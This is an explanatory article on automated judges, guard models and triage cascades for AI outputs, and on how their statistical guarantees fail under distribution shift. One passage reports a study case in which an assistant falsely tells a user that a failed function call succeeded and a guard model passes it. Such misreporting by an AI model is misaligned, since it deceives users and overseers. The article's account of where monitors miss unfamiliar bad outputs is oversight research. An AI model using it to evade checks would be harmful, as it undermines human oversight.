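# Automated evaluation and triage of AI outputs under distribution shift

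## How automated checks divide outputs between machines and experts

Automated evaluation uses a program or a model, instead of a person, to judge an AI system's output. Triage then sends outputs that pass the check to users without expert review, and sends the rest to someone qualified to read them. Developers use triage because a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can produce thousands of answers, pieces of computer code or mathematical arguments in the time a specialist needs to read a handful.

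Older checks compared an output with a reference text. The BLEU metric, for instance, counts the short word sequences that the two share, so it is of little use for an open question with many good answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from such metrics to the present default, in which a second LLM reads the output alongside written criteria and returns a verdict. Any model or program that scores outputs in this way is an automated judge. A guard model is an automated judge trained to label conversations or outputs safe or unsafe. GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of the seventeen judges that Li and colleagues compared, cost about $12 per thousand verdicts, and this cost recurs with every new model version and batch of outputs.

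Developers tune an automated check on past cases. A distribution shift occurs when the cases the check receives differ from those. The check may then send experts more outputs than they can read, or it may keep approving outputs at its usual rate even though more of them are bad.

### One output in a cascade

A cascade is a sequence of checking stages, or tiers, each of which settles the cases it is confident about and passes on the rest. Suppose a company's chatbot has answered a question about scanning a computer network for weak points. The topic is awkward because requests that would help an attacker look much like the daily requests of network defenders, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

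A rule or a small model checks the answer first. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes GuardChain, a pipeline that uses both to screen prompts. A filter compares the text with known attack patterns in under a millisecond. A small classifier on an ordinary processor then scores the prompts the filter leaves undecided, and a larger model handles those the classifier scores with low confidence. Each stage returns a verdict of block, allow or escalate. The chatbot's answer contains no forbidden pattern, so it moves on to the small classifier.

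At Google DeepMind, the small classifier is a probe that takes the monitored model's internal activations as input. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues give it two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. A score at or below τ₁ counts as harmless, a score at or above τ₂ counts as harmful, and anything in between goes to an LLM. When about 8% of cases went to the LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost, though the error bars are wide. The researchers ran these probes on users' prompts rather than the model's answers, but the two thresholds would work the same way on outputs.

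An answer that scores between the thresholds goes to a stronger judge, which returns a probability for each possible label. The largest probability serves as the judge's confidence. If the judge puts "acceptable" at 0.7 and the operator requires 0.9, the answer goes to an expert. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends keeping expert review for cases that depend on subjective judgement or on interpreting a policy, with an LLM marking the relevant clauses for the reviewer. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a similar mix of blocklists, classifiers and human review for material that sexually exploits children.

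A stronger judge does not always give better results. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its model, which reasons from a written policy and is slow and expensive to run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that backing a fast judge with a slow one does not help where the slow judge repeats the fast one's errors. In tests for GuardChain, only 23% of the errors of two candidate models overlapped. The JEV study, however, found close agreement between GPT-6 and JEV, a cheap judge that returns label probabilities and no text. On the 2,332 items where JEV's confidence was at its maximum, the two were both right or both wrong on all but two, so passing those items to the more expensive judge would have corrected at most two errors.

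### Measuring the division of labour

Coverage is the share of outputs on which the automated tiers give a verdict that the operator accepts without a human. The escalation rate is the share that goes to human experts. If every output ends up in one place or the other, the two add up to 100%. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted automated verdicts:

selective risk = wrong verdicts accepted ÷ all verdicts accepted

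To choose the confidence threshold, an operator needs a calibration set, i.e. a collection of cases that experts have already labelled. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, provided that confidence tracks correctness, lowers selective risk as well. (How much a calibration set can guarantee is a statistical question, and the answer depends on new cases resembling the old.)

The coverage possible at a given level of risk varies widely. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports the coverage of several LLM judges at fixed ceilings on error. With a ceiling of 25%, even the smallest judge covered nearly all of two easy sets of trivia questions. On two harder sets, with a ceiling of 20%, the same judge covered less than 15%, while the larger judges covered more than 80%. Li and colleagues found a similar spread in their cascade of JEV and GPT-6, whose last tier is GPT-6 rather than a person.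 JEV sent GPT-6 31% of the pairs of answers in one held-out test and 74% in a second, which used two new and harder workloads and for which the researchers had reset the thresholds on local labels. The cascade was at least as accurate as GPT-6 alone in both tests, but the saving on GPT-6's fee fell from 59% in the first to about a quarter in the second.

A check's recall is the share of bad outputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. One published false positive rate comes from Anthropic, which runs a probe on all traffic to its Claude models and passes what the probe flags to a stronger set of classifiers. *Exstill* (2026), summarising the company's own figures, reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic and used about 1% extra computation. Recall in live use is much harder to measure, because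 nobody reads the bad outputs that the check misses. Yet operators reduce recall when they use the later tiers less. In GuardChain, narrowing the band of uncertainty led to fewer calls to the large model and more missed attacks.

### How the cases change

Let x stand for a case and y for its correct label, good or bad. Their joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x), and the textbook kinds of shift differ in which part of the distribution changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines three: covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. Automated checks also face at least two other changes that do not fit neatly into these categories.

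Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label for a given input, p(y | x), does not. For example, the DeepMind probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, although what counts as a harmful request had not changed. This was partly because a probe that averages its score over the whole text can miss a harmful passage when most of the text is harmless. The researchers got better results with designs that take the highest score in the text, or in a short window of it. Training on long prompts could have achieved similar results, but would have cost more than ten times as much.

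In label shift, the frequency of each class changes but the cases within each class stay the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of fraudulent transactions that are much rarer in the training data than in use. Because p(x | y) does not change, recall and the false positive rate do not change either, and a report of those two rates would not reveal the shift. But the number of misses grows in proportion to the number of bad cases. If fraud doubles, a check that catches three quarters of all fraud misses twice as many frauds as before.

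Concept shift is a change in the standard, so that the same output deserves a different verdict. It can be deliberate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI often launches new models under stricter policies, then adjusts those policies as it learns how people use the model. It can also be unplanned. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants revised their criteria while grading LLM outputs. Two of them initially wanted every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing some responses they wanted only most to be. For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate a research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of ten, which could be chance, but individuals agreed only moderately with their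 own earlier ratings (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). An automated judge tuned to the first round of ratings seemed to pick better ideas for the second, but the gain disappeared when the study corrected for the change in how each person rated the repeated idea. These results are as much evidence of noisy raters as of a changing standard, and a judge tuned on a single round of ratings will learn either one.

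*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) distinguishes new kinds of case from the three textbook shifts, because they belong to no class that the system has learned. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built an example around function calls, the commands an LLM uses to operate other software. In their training data, every function call succeeded and was labeled "safe". In the test, a call failed, the assistant told the user that it had worked, and the guard model passed the conversation. Nothing in the guard model's training had separated the presence of a function call from an honest report of its result.

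Lastly, the model that writes the outputs may change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, separate this change in the responses from a change in the questions. They trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to mathematics problems, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger models. Every judge lost accuracy under all three training methods, and retraining on the newer answers helped. Judges trained on strong answers generalized somewhat better to weak ones. Upgrading a chatbot can therefore make the automated check on it less accurate, even if users' questions stay the same.

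### Unfamiliar, difficult, wrong

A case is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a system when it is unlike the cases used to train or tune that system. This is easily confused with difficulty, but a case can be of an entirely familiar type and still be difficult, meaning that the verdict is hard to reach. In many settings, confidence is a fair guide to difficulty. When JEV's confidence fell below 0.6, it was right 55% of the time, and GPT-6 also did worse on those items than on others. But confidence is not a dependable guide. Li and colleagues asked three LLM judges whether free-form answers contained fabrications, without giving them a reference text, and all three scored little better than chance while reporting an average confidence above 0.9.

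A classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has features that the classifier uses to tell the two animals apart, the classifier will confidently label it a cat or a dog. Yet it may be unsure about a blurred photograph of a cat, even though it was trained on cats. A cascade that routes by confidence would send the cat to an expert and accept the airplane's label without review.

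An unfamiliar output can be harmless. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language outside their training set, to see how often a monitor would flag them just for being unfamiliar. Their monitors combine a guard model with an OOD detector, which scores how much a case differs from the reference data without judging whether it is good or bad. The combination can catch failures that the guard model misses, but experts also spend some time reviewing harmless conversations. Developers can reduce that time by adding unusual but harmless conversations to the training data.

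### A worked example

For example, a service might produce 10,000 outputs a day, of which 200 are bad. If its check flags 150 of the bad ones and 850 of the 9,800 good ones, experts read the 1,000 flagged outputs and 50 bad ones pass. Recall is 75%, the false positive rate is about 8.7%, and the escalation rate is 10%. The check clears 9,000 outputs, so coverage is 90% and selective risk is 50 in 9,000, or 0.56%.

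Then a new kind of case arrives and makes up 5% of traffic, or 500 outputs a day. A fifth of these, 100, are bad, and the check catches only 10 of them and misses 90. If it flags good outputs of the new kind at the old rate, it adds about 35 false alarms. The other 9,500 outputs behave as before and yield 950 flags and 47.5 misses. Experts now receive 950 + 10 + 35 = 995 outputs, and the misses total 47.5 + 90, or about 138.

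| | Before the shift | After the shift | After the shift, all new cases to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that experts read | 1,000 | about 995 | about 1,450 |
| Bad outputs among them | 150 | about 152 | about 242 |
| Bad outputs that pass | 50 | about 138 | about 48 |
| Share of bad outputs that reach an expert | 75% | 53% | 84% |
| Selective risk | 0.56% | 1.5% | 0.56% |

The number of bad outputs that reach users has nearly tripled, but the experts can't tell from their queue. It is as long as before, and the proportion of bad outputs in it has changed by less than half a percentage point, so a steady queue does not show that the check still works. The increase is entirely among the 9,005 outputs that the check cleared. Experts could detect it by reviewing a random selection of those outputs, called an audit sample.

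If the operator can recognise the new cases and sends all of them to experts, the misses fall to about 48, slightly fewer than before the shift, and the queue rises to about 1,450. The experts read about 455 more outputs a day and catch 90 more bad ones. This assumes that detectors can pick out the new cases, that reviewers stay accurate with nearly 50% more to read, and that they have the extra hours. If the experts can manage only 1,000 readings a day, and the new cases take up 500 of them, about 450 flagged outputs of the old kinds go unread. If the operator releases those, about 115 bad outputs pass, which is fewer than the 138 that pass when the new cases are not all sent to experts, but far more than 48.

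The extra work takes about five readings for each bad output caught, while the experts' ordinary queue takes nearly seven. It is therefore a better use of their time, but only because the new cases are so often bad. If they were bad at the everyday rate of 2%, and the check still missed nine in ten bad outputs, the same policy would take about fifty readings for each one caught. The operator cannot tell which situation applies until someone has read a good number of the new cases.

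## What statistical guarantees promise, and how a shift breaks them

An operator rarely knows a check's error rates in advance, as the worked example assumed, and has to estimate them from a calibration set. The operator must then decide how likely a verdict has to be right before it can stand without review. The oldest rule for this compares costs. In 1970 C. K. Chow published an analysis of the reject option, which allows a classifier to decline to answer, and *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) credits him with the first method for finding the best point at which to decline. In triage, the rule is to accept a verdict only when its expected error costs less than a review:

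(1 − p) × L < c

Here p is the probability that the verdict is right, L is the cost of accepting a wrong verdict, and c is the cost of a review. If a review costs $5 and a wrong verdict costs $100, the operator should accept verdicts that are more than 95% likely to be right. If a wrong verdict costs $1,000, the threshold rises to 99.5%.

The rule gives the lowest expected cost if all three numbers are correct, but operators often have none of them. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out how hard it would be to quantify the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. The probability p is no easier to estimate, and Kotte's results suggest that a judge's reported confidence is a poor substitute. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), language models reported average confidence between 74% and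 97% on tasks where their actual error rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's alternative doesn't require costs or true probabilities. The operator sets a ceiling on selective risk and uses the judge's confidence only to rank cases, so a reported 0.9 doesn't have to mean a 90% chance of being correct.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

The operator picks two numbers: α, the highest selective risk that is acceptable, and δ, the acceptable probability of choosing a threshold that breaks this ceiling. For a given threshold, suppose the judge's confidence is high enough on n of the calibration cases, and that k of those n verdicts are wrong. If the true selective risk is R, the number of errors in n accepted cases follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound U on the risk is the solution of

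Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) Uʲ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer when the true risk is U. If the true risk were any higher than U, a result this good would be rarer than δ. The threshold passes if U is no higher than α.

With a ceiling of 10% and a δ of 10% (90% confidence), 10 wrong verdicts out of 200 accepted give an upper bound of about 7.6%, so the threshold passes. Fifteen wrong verdicts give an upper bound of about 10.5%, so it fails, even though the observed error rate is only 7.5%. A judge with a true risk of 10% would make 15 or fewer errors about 14% of the time, which is more than the 10% the operator agreed to tolerate. Fourteen errors would just pass. Simpler formulas give looser bounds. The Hoeffding bound in Kotte's paper adds a margin that depends only on the number of cases.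 With 10 errors in 200, that bound is nearly 14%, so the threshold would fail.

An operator will want to test many thresholds, and each test is another chance to pass a bad one by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the probability of at least one false pass in N independent tests as 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. With twenty tests and a δ of 10%, that is 88%. Tests on a single calibration set overlap, so the real probability is lower, but it can still be well above 10%. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by searching in about log₂ m steps, where m is the size of the calibration set, and dividing δ by the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they could cap the error rate at 1% with 99.9% confidence and still accept 78% of the images.

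Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a method that avoids dividing δ at all. Before looking at the calibration labels, the operator lists the thresholds from strict to lenient. The operator then tests them in that order, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed. If even the strictest one fails, every case goes to a human. With 400 calibration cases, the results might be:

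| Confidence threshold | Verdicts accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 5.2% | pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% | pass |
| 0.85 | 280 | 24 | 8.6% | 11.1% | fail, stop |

The operator adopts 0.90 and can expect coverage of about 50%. If 15 of the 200 verdicts had been wrong, the sequence would have stopped one step earlier, at a coverage of about 25%. Those five extra errors in the calibration set would have raised the experts' share of the work from about half to about three quarters.

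The fixed order makes a correction for repeated testing unnecessary. Suppose some thresholds on the list have a true risk above α. The procedure can adopt one of them only if the first of them passes its test. It tests that threshold only once, and the threshold passes with probability at most δ, so the probability of adopting any bad threshold is also at most δ.

Testing thresholds in sequence is weakest at the strictest thresholds, where the judge accepts few cases. Even a judge that makes no errors needs 22 accepted calibration cases to pass a 10% ceiling at 90% confidence, 230 to pass a 1% ceiling, and 460 to pass a 0.5% ceiling. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the strictest threshold failed and ended the sequence, although later ones would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues exclude thresholds that accept fewer than 25 calibration cases, and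 allow the sequence to start from several points if the operator divides δ among them.

Stopping at the first failure also works badly when confidence doesn't track correctness. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, asked judges to pick the best of several answers and measured how often a stricter threshold led to lower agreement with people. For one large judge on summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons between thresholds with five candidates and 34% with twenty (50% would mean that confidence was useless for ordering). They see this as a threat to the guarantee itself. But Angelopoulos and colleagues show that any order fixed in advance is valid, so a poor order should reduce coverage without breaking the ceiling.

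*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied the procedure to LLM judges and to cascades, with a threshold for each tier. In the paper's main test, the procedure met its target in about nine runs out of ten, which is all that 90% confidence means. About one calibration set in ten may produce a threshold that misses the target, and the operator can't tell whether theirs did. The error ceiling is also an average over all accepted verdicts, so a judge that is wrong on 3% of short answers and 20% of long ones can satisfy it if nearly all the answers are short.

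### Exchangeability

The binomial formula requires the calibration cases and future cases to be independent draws from one distribution. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, requires a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability. The calibration cases and a new case are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, so swapping the new case with an old one doesn't change the probabilities.

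*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic argument, which is about ranks. Each possible label for a case gets a score for how badly it fits, e.g. one minus the probability that the judge assigns to it. An operator with 99 calibration cases computes the score of each case's correct label and uses the 90th smallest as a threshold. The operator doesn't know the next case's correct label, but under exchangeability that label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% probability (ignoring ties) of being among the 90 smallest, and so no higher than the threshold. If the operator keeps every label that scores no higher than the threshold, the set of kept labels contains the correct one 90% of the time. A single label in the set can serve as a verdict, while a case whose set contains both "acceptable"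 and "unacceptable" goes to an expert.

The hit rate is the share of sets that contain the correct label. Conformal papers call this coverage, but it is different from the coverage of a triage system. A guaranteed hit rate is weaker than a ceiling on selective risk. If half the sets contain both labels, those sets always include the correct one, so all the errors fall in the other half. A 90% hit rate then allows a 20% error rate among the verdicts the operator accepts.

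Ordinary practice can easily violate exchangeability. A calibration set from last spring contains none of the questions users began asking in the summer. An operator may build the set from outputs that experts had already reviewed for other reasons. These are mostly outputs the judge was unsure about, so their error rate is weak evidence of the error rate among outputs it cleared with confidence.

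### What a few new cases do to the ceiling

A small share of new cases is enough to break a guarantee. Suppose that the accepted verdicts have a true error rate of 8%, under a ceiling of 10%. Then a new kind of case arrives and comes to make up 5% of the accepted verdicts, and the judge is wrong about 60% of those:

0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.6% + 3.0% = 10.6%

The judge is as accurate as before on the old cases, but the selective risk is now above the ceiling. At these error rates, the risk passes the ceiling once the new kind of case makes up about 4% of accepted verdicts. Because the risk depends on the share of accepted verdicts rather than the share of traffic, it rises most when the judge is confident about cases unlike any it has seen, like the classifier that labels an airplane a cat or a dog.

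The operator does not know that the error rate on the new kind of case is 60%. The calibration set contains no such cases, so its labels give no information about that rate, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall risk could therefore be anywhere from 7.6% to 12.6%. Adding ten times as many old cases would give a more precise estimate of the 8% error rate on old cases, but no information about the rate on new ones.

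An operator could leave a margin for the new kind of case. If it makes up 5% of accepted verdicts and the judge might be wrong about all of them, the overall risk stays within the 10% ceiling as long as the risk on old cases is at most about 5.3%. Once the new kind reaches 10% of accepted verdicts, no threshold can guarantee the ceiling by lowering the risk on old cases alone.

### Reweighting the old cases

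The operator has a better chance of correcting the error estimate when the new cases are of kinds that were rare in the calibration set but not absent. Suppose the 200 accepted cases in the example were 180 short answers, of which 6 were wrong, and 20 long ones, of which 4 were wrong. If long answers now make up half of what the judge accepts, the operator can give each long case a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 and each short case a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56. This weighting raises the estimated error rate from 5% to 11.7%.

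Tibshirani and colleagues apply such weights to conformal prediction. Each weight is the likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The method restores the guaranteed hit rate if three conditions hold. The operator must know the ratio. The correct label for a given input must not have changed, so the shift must be a covariate shift. Every input that can occur now must also have been possible before, because otherwise the ratio divides by zero. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats label shift in the same way, with weights that compensate for the changed frequency of each label.

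Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method by predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections over 5,000 random splits of a dataset. Their intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time on average without a shift, and 82.2% under an artificial covariate shift. Using the true weights raised the average to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits because a few heavily weighted cases largely determined the intervals. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², gives 72 for the 200 short and long answers, so the experts' 200 labels are about as informative as 72 equally weighted ones.

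The researchers in that test created the shift themselves, so they knew the weights. An operator has to estimate them, usually by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its probabilities into ratios. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that raw text has far too many dimensions for this to be feasible. The estimated ratio for a new prompt can also be so large that the method returns every possible label. That set is certain to contain the right answer, but in triage the expert then has to read everything.

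Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 that doesn't depend on the kind of shift. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, the operator chooses a fixed weight for each calibration case, and the hit rate falls short of its target by an amount that depends on these weights and the total variation distance between the old and new data. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the mixture above, 5% of accepted verdicts were of a new kind, so the distance was at most 0.05 and the error rate could rise by at most five percentage points. This limit holds even if the standard of judgement changes. But the distance depends on the correct labels of the new cases, so an operator without those labels cannot calculate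 the shortfall.

Lin and colleagues try to make the weights practical for language models. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They train the classifier on embeddings of the calibration prompts and of a batch of new prompts, which need no labels. They then replace the new prompt's own weight, which can become enormous, with the largest weight among the calibration cases, and compute one threshold for the whole batch.

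They tested this on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% target, every model had a hit rate well below the target on some pairs, and several models did on more than half. The new method raised every model's median hit rate, with the largest gains where the shortfall had been worst. Its sets were only modestly larger, but some pairs still fell short of the target. The researchers compared it mainly with ordinary conformal prediction, which does not account for shift, so the tests do not show that it is better than other corrections.

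Their theorem has a shortfall term as well. It is small if prompts with similar embeddings also have similar distributions of scores, which cannot be checked from a batch of unlabelled prompts. A false report about a failed function call, like the one the guard model passed, may have nearly the same embedding as a true report, although only the true one is safe. The weights would then treat the old, safe cases as good evidence about the new, unsafe one. The method does at least become more conservative as relevant cases run out. By the paper's formulas, it must return every label when the target is 90% and the effective sample size is below nine, so the whole batch goes to experts.

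### Adjusting the threshold as errors appear

Another approach is to give up on predicting the effect of a shift and respond to errors as they occur. Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference for this purpose in 2021. Applied to a confidence threshold λ, the idea is to update it after every case:

new λ = old λ + γ × (e − α)

where e is 1 if the operator accepted a verdict that turned out to be wrong, and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how quickly the threshold moves. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.01, each accepted error raises the threshold by 0.009, and every other case lowers it by 0.001.

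Adding up these steps gives a guarantee that holds under any shift. The threshold's total movement is γ times the sum of the (e − α) terms. No verdict passes a threshold above 1, so the threshold can't keep rising, and the errors therefore can't keep exceeding their allowance. With γ = 0.01, the average of e over 10,000 cases can exceed α by at most about one percentage point.

That average covers all cases, including those sent to experts, for which e is 0 by definition. If coverage is 50%, an average of 10% allows a selective risk of 20%. The guarantee also applies only over the long run, so it allows a week of high error after a shift if error is low enough in the weeks around it. And because there is only one threshold, if the judge is more confident about the new cases than the old ones, raising the threshold will first send experts many old cases on which the judge was right.

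To compute e, the method also requires feedback on whether each accepted verdict was correct, which triage does not normally produce. The operator would have to pay for labels on those verdicts too, or at least on an audit sample of them.

Kotte tested adaptive thresholds on language models that extracted names from text and answered questions. When the cases came in dataset order, as a stand-in for gradual drift, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 settings and the adaptive one missed in 1. However, the sign of the update is reversed in the paper, so errors lower the threshold and let more verdicts through. Unless this is a misprint, the results for the adaptive method are hard to interpret.

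### A threshold for each group

Operators can also divide cases into groups, such as short and long answers or different languages, and certify a threshold for each. Saeed and colleagues use the sequential test described above to do this for the kinds of data their system already covers, and they apply a stricter threshold to inputs that resemble none of them.

Setting a separate threshold for each group protects against changes in the mix of groups. If the selective risk in every group is at most 10%, it is at most 10% in any combination of them, so the operator doesn't need to estimate any weights. However, each group needs enough labelled cases. In the example, 4 errors in 20 long answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 36%. More groups also mean more chances of a false pass. To be 90% sure of ten groups at once, the operator can test each at 99% confidence, which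 requires 44 accepted cases per group rather than 22 if the judge makes no errors.

A case that belongs to none of the groups has no guarantee. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts nobody has seen before, and for these they report only how often the error rate exceeded the target in their tests. The stricter threshold for unknown inputs is a sensible precaution, but the operator has calibrated that threshold on other data.

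### What no method can certify

A procedure that relies only on old labels and new, unlabelled outputs cannot determine whether a judge's verdicts on a new kind of output are right. Two services could have identical calibration sets and receive identical new outputs, yet the judge's confident verdicts on those outputs could all be right in the first service and all wrong in the second. Any such procedure has the same information in both services, so it must make the same decisions. If it accepts the verdicts, it fails in the second service, and if it escalates them, it sends the first service's outputs for unnecessary review. Assuming covariate shift does not help, because the old cases have the same correct labels in both services and include none of the new kind of output.

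In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David and colleagues proved a related result about algorithms that learn from labelled data from an old distribution and only unlabelled data from a new one. Assuming covariate shift alone is not enough for such an algorithm to succeed on the new data. The two input distributions must also be similar, and some classifier of the type under consideration must do well on both.

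Kotte asks a more practical question: how much work must go to humans when the judge is simply not good enough? Let μ be the error rate if the operator accepted every verdict. If μ is above the ceiling α, and a verdict counts as either right or wrong, the share of cases that the operator has to escalate is at least

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

This minimum assumes a perfect ranking, in which the model got every case sent to an expert wrong. If 240 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, for example, the operator has to send 156 of those to experts to leave 84 errors among the other 844, just under 10%. With real confidence scores, experts also receive many correct verdicts, so the share they have to review is higher. An operator can calculate the minimum before testing any thresholds, but needs the error rate on the new cases, which again requires some labels.

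In Kotte's experiments, certification was reliable without a shift but usually failed under one. Across 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and ceiling, the most successful method certified only 80, largely because the models' error rates were too high. Over five random splits of the data, however, only 1 of the 409 certificates it issued was wrong. Kotte then calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, for example on names in newspaper text and then on names in informal online writing. Error rates on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%, so meeting a 10% ceiling required escalating at least a third of cases on the dataset with the lowest error rate and more than four fifths on the one with the highest. A fixed threshold broke the ceiling in 14 of 16 such transfers, as did the adaptive one at every step size. The few runs that met the ceiling escalated nearly everything.

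One monitor in the study met the ceiling in all 16 transfers. It updates its evidence after every case and accepts verdicts only while that evidence supports the ceiling. On easier streams, where the ceiling was achievable, it accepted between 65% and 97% of cases. However, it needs the correct label for every case, including those where it doesn't accept the verdict. Kotte proves that a method that gets labels only for accepted cases cannot give the same guarantee under arbitrary shift, unless it accepts nothing. Where a program can check the answers, labels for every case may be easy to get. If only experts can supply labels, they would have to read every output, and the automated judge would save them no work.

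## What a sample of expert labels can reveal

When experts can't label every output, they can label a sample. A few hundred labels can give a fair estimate of a model's average quality, but they may not include any examples of a failure that affects one output in ten thousand.

### Estimating average quality

If experts accept 180 of 200 randomly chosen outputs, the operator can estimate that 90% of all outputs are good, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many labels. An automated judge could score thousands more outputs cheaply, but the share it approves is usually a biased estimate of the share that are good, because the number of good outputs it rejects rarely equals the number of bad ones it approves.

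Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the expert labels to measure this bias and remove it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, describe the estimator, which in words is

estimate = judge's approval rate on unlabelled outputs + (experts' approval rate − judge's approval rate, both on labelled outputs)

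Suppose the judge approves 91% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. Of 200 outputs that experts also labelled, the judge approves 186 (93%) and the experts approve 180 (90%). The estimated expert approval rate is then 91% + (90% − 93%) = 88%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled outputs are random draws from the same distribution. But a bad judge adds noise. Let s be the expert's verdict on an output (1 for good, 0 for bad) and s̃ the judge's. With n expert labels and a practically unlimited number of judge verdicts, the variance of the PPI estimate is Var(s̃ − s) ÷ n, while the variance from labels alone is Var(s) ÷ n. If the judge is often wrong, the operator would do better to ignore it. The usual remedy is to take a weighted average of the two estimates, with the weights that minimise the variance. The judge's verdicts then have the same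 effect as multiplying the number of expert labels by at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between s and s̃. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no verdicts, unless it models how the verdicts depend on the content of each case.

Their main theorem limits ρ² to one half when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Using the judge then helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels, however many outputs it scores. This limit can apply even to fairly useful judges. A judge that approves everything agrees with the truth exactly as often as the model is right. Flagging a bad output raises the agreement and flagging a good one lowers it, so the limit applies whenever at least half of the judge's flags are false alarms.

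For example, take a model that is right 90% of the time, and a judge that approves 95% of good outputs (its sensitivity) and rejects 45% of bad ones (its specificity). Here specificity is the same thing as recall, and the false positive rate is one minus sensitivity. The judge agrees with the truth on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90% of outputs, so the limit applies. It approves 91% of outputs overall, and the squared correlation is

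ρ² = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.95 − 0.91)² ÷ (0.91 × 0.09) ≈ 0.18

The gain is therefore 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2, so a thousand expert labels plus any number of judge verdicts are about as informative as 1,200 expert labels. Without the weighting, PPI would be slightly worse than the labels alone. For the gain to approach 2, bad outputs would have to be rare, and the judge would have to catch all of them while keeping false alarms to half of its flags.

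Dorner and colleagues looked for larger gains on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they marked models' answers against those of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet or Llama 3 70B instead of the official key. The gain was below two, and often far below, except when the strongest judges marked Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and human experts each chose the better of two chatbot answers, the gain came close to two for some models but did not reach it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain, but it was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a stronger model. These models all date from 2024 or earlier. Today's judges are much better, but so are the models they evaluate, and the theorem depends only on how the two compare.

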